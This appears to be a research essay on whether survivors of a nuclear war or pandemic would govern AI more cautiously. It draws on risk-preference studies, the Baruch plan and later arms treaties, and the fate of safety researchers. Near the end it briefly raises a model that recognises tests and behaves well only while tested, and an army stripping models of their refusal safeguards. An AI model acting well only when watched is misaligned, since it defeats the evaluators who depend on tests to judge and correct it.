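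The wider literature is just as divided. *The Impact of Violence on Individual Risk Preferences* (Jakiela and Ozier, 2019) found that Kenya's election violence, which interrupted a survey of more than 5,000 young people, made respondents much more averse to risk. Baumann (2016), a student thesis, collected 58 studies of wars, disasters and other shocks. About half found that people became more cautious, a quarter that they became bolder, and the rest found no effect or a mixed one.

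The studies probably disagree partly because they group together people who had different experiences. Kibris and Uler found that living in a conflict zone made men more tolerant of risk, while traumatic direct experience of violence made them extremely averse to it. A village can contain both kinds of people, so its average risk tolerance could rise or fall. *An Empirical Exploration of the Near-Term and Persistent Effects of Conflict* found enough variation among people in northern Uganda that it could explain the conflicting averages elsewhere. Timing may also matter, since the Kenyan interviews took place soon after the violence and the Burundian experiments years later. Some studies also used real money, while others used only hypothetical choices.

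None of these studies covers generals, ministers or heads of AI companies, yet a handful of such people would decide whether to train or release a dangerous model. If individuals react as differently as the Ugandan data suggest, the average survivor's reaction is a poor guide to what a particular leader would do. Institutions that could overrule a reckless leader would then matter more than how survivors react on average.

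### What governments did after 1945

The Second World War is the closest thing to a test of such institutions. It killed 2–4% of humanity and ended with a new weapon that frightened even the people who built it. Governments then tried to cooperate. They founded the United Nations in 1945, and its first resolution, in January 1946, set up a commission to control atomic energy.

In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, a financier representing the United States, presented the commission with a plan based on a report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous step in making a bomb, starting with uranium mining, license harmless uses, and send inspectors into every country. Baruch added that no state should be able to veto the punishment of violators. Once the system was working, the United States would give up its bombs.

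The Soviet Union proposed the reverse order, in which everyone would first ban and destroy the weapons and then agree on controls. Moscow thought Baruch's plan would let foreigners inspect Soviet industry while the Americans kept their bombs and, whatever happened later, their knowledge of how to make them. Washington thought the Soviet plan would have it give up its bombs in return for a promise. Seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the United States tested a bomb on a fleet of old warships in the Pacific, which probably made agreement harder. The commission approved Baruch's plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan couldn't go ahead without Soviet consent.

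Fear of another war made both governments want the bomb more. The American arsenal grew from 50 weapons in 1948 to over 31,000 in 1967. Safety suffered. In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb exploded with two and a half times the expected force because its designers had misjudged how one of its materials would react. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

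The important nuclear treaties came after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 limited the spread of nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but only nine have them now. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit some of their missiles.

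These agreements show that bitter rivals can cooperate on a dangerous technology, but it took them 18 years to sign the test ban. By then each side could destroy the other, both had recently been badly frightened, and each could detect most forbidden tests without entering the other's territory. Underground tests were hard to tell from earthquakes, and the treaty left them out.

After a NATO–Russia war, China would be in much the same position as the United States in 1946. Its ruined rivals might suspect that a Chinese proposal for international control of AI was a scheme to preserve China's lead, and China might see a proposal from them as an attempt to take that lead away. With AI, there might be less than 18 years to settle the matter. But control could be easier than it was for Baruch, because uranium turned up in many countries, whereas after a war perhaps only one or two places would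 be making advanced chips, and inspectors there could track every new one.

### Whether fear of one technology carries over to another

Survivors of a nuclear war would certainly fear nuclear weapons, but they might not fear AI. Beckstead thinks that a disaster of one kind rarely makes people more careful about other kinds. People cite the 1918 influenza when they argue for preparing against new diseases, but it did little to make anyone careful about nuclear weapons. MacAskill doubts that a warning helps much even against the same danger. He judges that the world is hardly better prepared for a pandemic than before COVID-19, and in some ways worse prepared, because the subject has become political and fewer people trust vaccines. Governments did adopt a pandemic agreement in May 2025, but without the United States.

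Japan is the only country to have suffered nuclear attack. It has never built nuclear weapons, but in December 1955, ten years after Hiroshima, it passed a law to promote nuclear power because it had little fuel of its own and needed the electricity. Fear of bombs did not stop Japan from building reactors, so it would be unlikely to stop people elsewhere from building data centres.

Caution about one technology has spread to another at least once. After the gas attacks of the First World War, the Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use in war of chemical weapons and also of germ weapons, which no army had yet used on a large scale. But it did not ban making them. A stronger treaty did so in 1972, but the Soviet Union still employed tens of thousands of people in a secret germ weapons programme after that.

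Whether survivors would take more care over AI safety could depend heavily on what caused the catastrophe. OscarD imagines a country that starts a nuclear war because it is losing the race to superintelligence. Survivors of that war would connect it with AI, as would survivors of a pandemic whose pathogen someone had designed with an AI model's help. Even so, one government could conclude that nobody should race, and another that it must never fall behind again.

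### Food, medicine and defence

Desperate people could rationally accept more risk from AI. Suppose a new model would cut everyone's chance of dying in the coming year by a tenth, but might also go wrong and kill them. If the normal chance of dying is 1%, someone who cared only about surviving the year would accept up to a 0.1% risk from the model. In a famine that was killing 20% of people a year, the same person would accept up to 2%, or 20 times as much. This calculation leaves out future generations, who would lose everything if the model went wrong and have no say in the decision.

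For food and medicine, survivors would rarely face this choice. They could get advice on planting, rationing or making antibiotics from existing models whose faults people already knew. An emergency doesn't always end testing, either. Pfizer and BioNTech developed a COVID-19 vaccine in under a year, but still ran a trial with some 44,000 volunteers before releasing it. They saved time by overlapping stages that normally follow one another, and AI developers could do some of this too if they had enough staff and chips.

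Defence would create stronger pressure to neglect safety than rationing would. A model that designs a ration plan only has to be good enough, but one that runs cyberattacks or guides drones has to be better than the enemy's. An army would therefore have reason to train new models quickly and to remove safeguards that made them refuse orders. How much care survivors took over AI might depend more on whether they were still at war than on how hungry they were.

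### Whether safety experts would survive

Even a cautious leader would need people who knew how to test a model. There are probably no more than several thousand of them worldwide, and they cluster in the same cities as the developers. Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters in San Francisco, and METR, which tests what AI systems can do on their own, is across the bay in Berkeley. The British government's AI Security Institute is in London, and its American counterpart belongs to an agency based just outside Washington. A NATO–Russia war could destroy all of these. Smaller institutes in Japan, South Korea and Singapore would be more likely to survive, as would Chinese safety researchers, who would then make up a large share of the field.

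Researchers publish many of their AI safety methods, so those methods would remain available even if the researchers died. A surviving team could download old tests, or find them on a local drive, and run them on a new model. Someone would still have to notice when a model had become capable enough to recognise a test and behave well only during the test.

In a pandemic, safety researchers would probably survive in about the same proportion as other AI researchers, since both can work from home, but their jobs would be less secure than other researchers' jobs. An independent evaluator needs money, computing time and permission to examine a developer's models. A company close to bankruptcy has little reason to pay for tests that could delay its next product, and a government short of chips might give the evaluators' share to hospitals or the army. A country could then have almost nobody checking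 its most powerful models, even if nearly all its safety experts survived.
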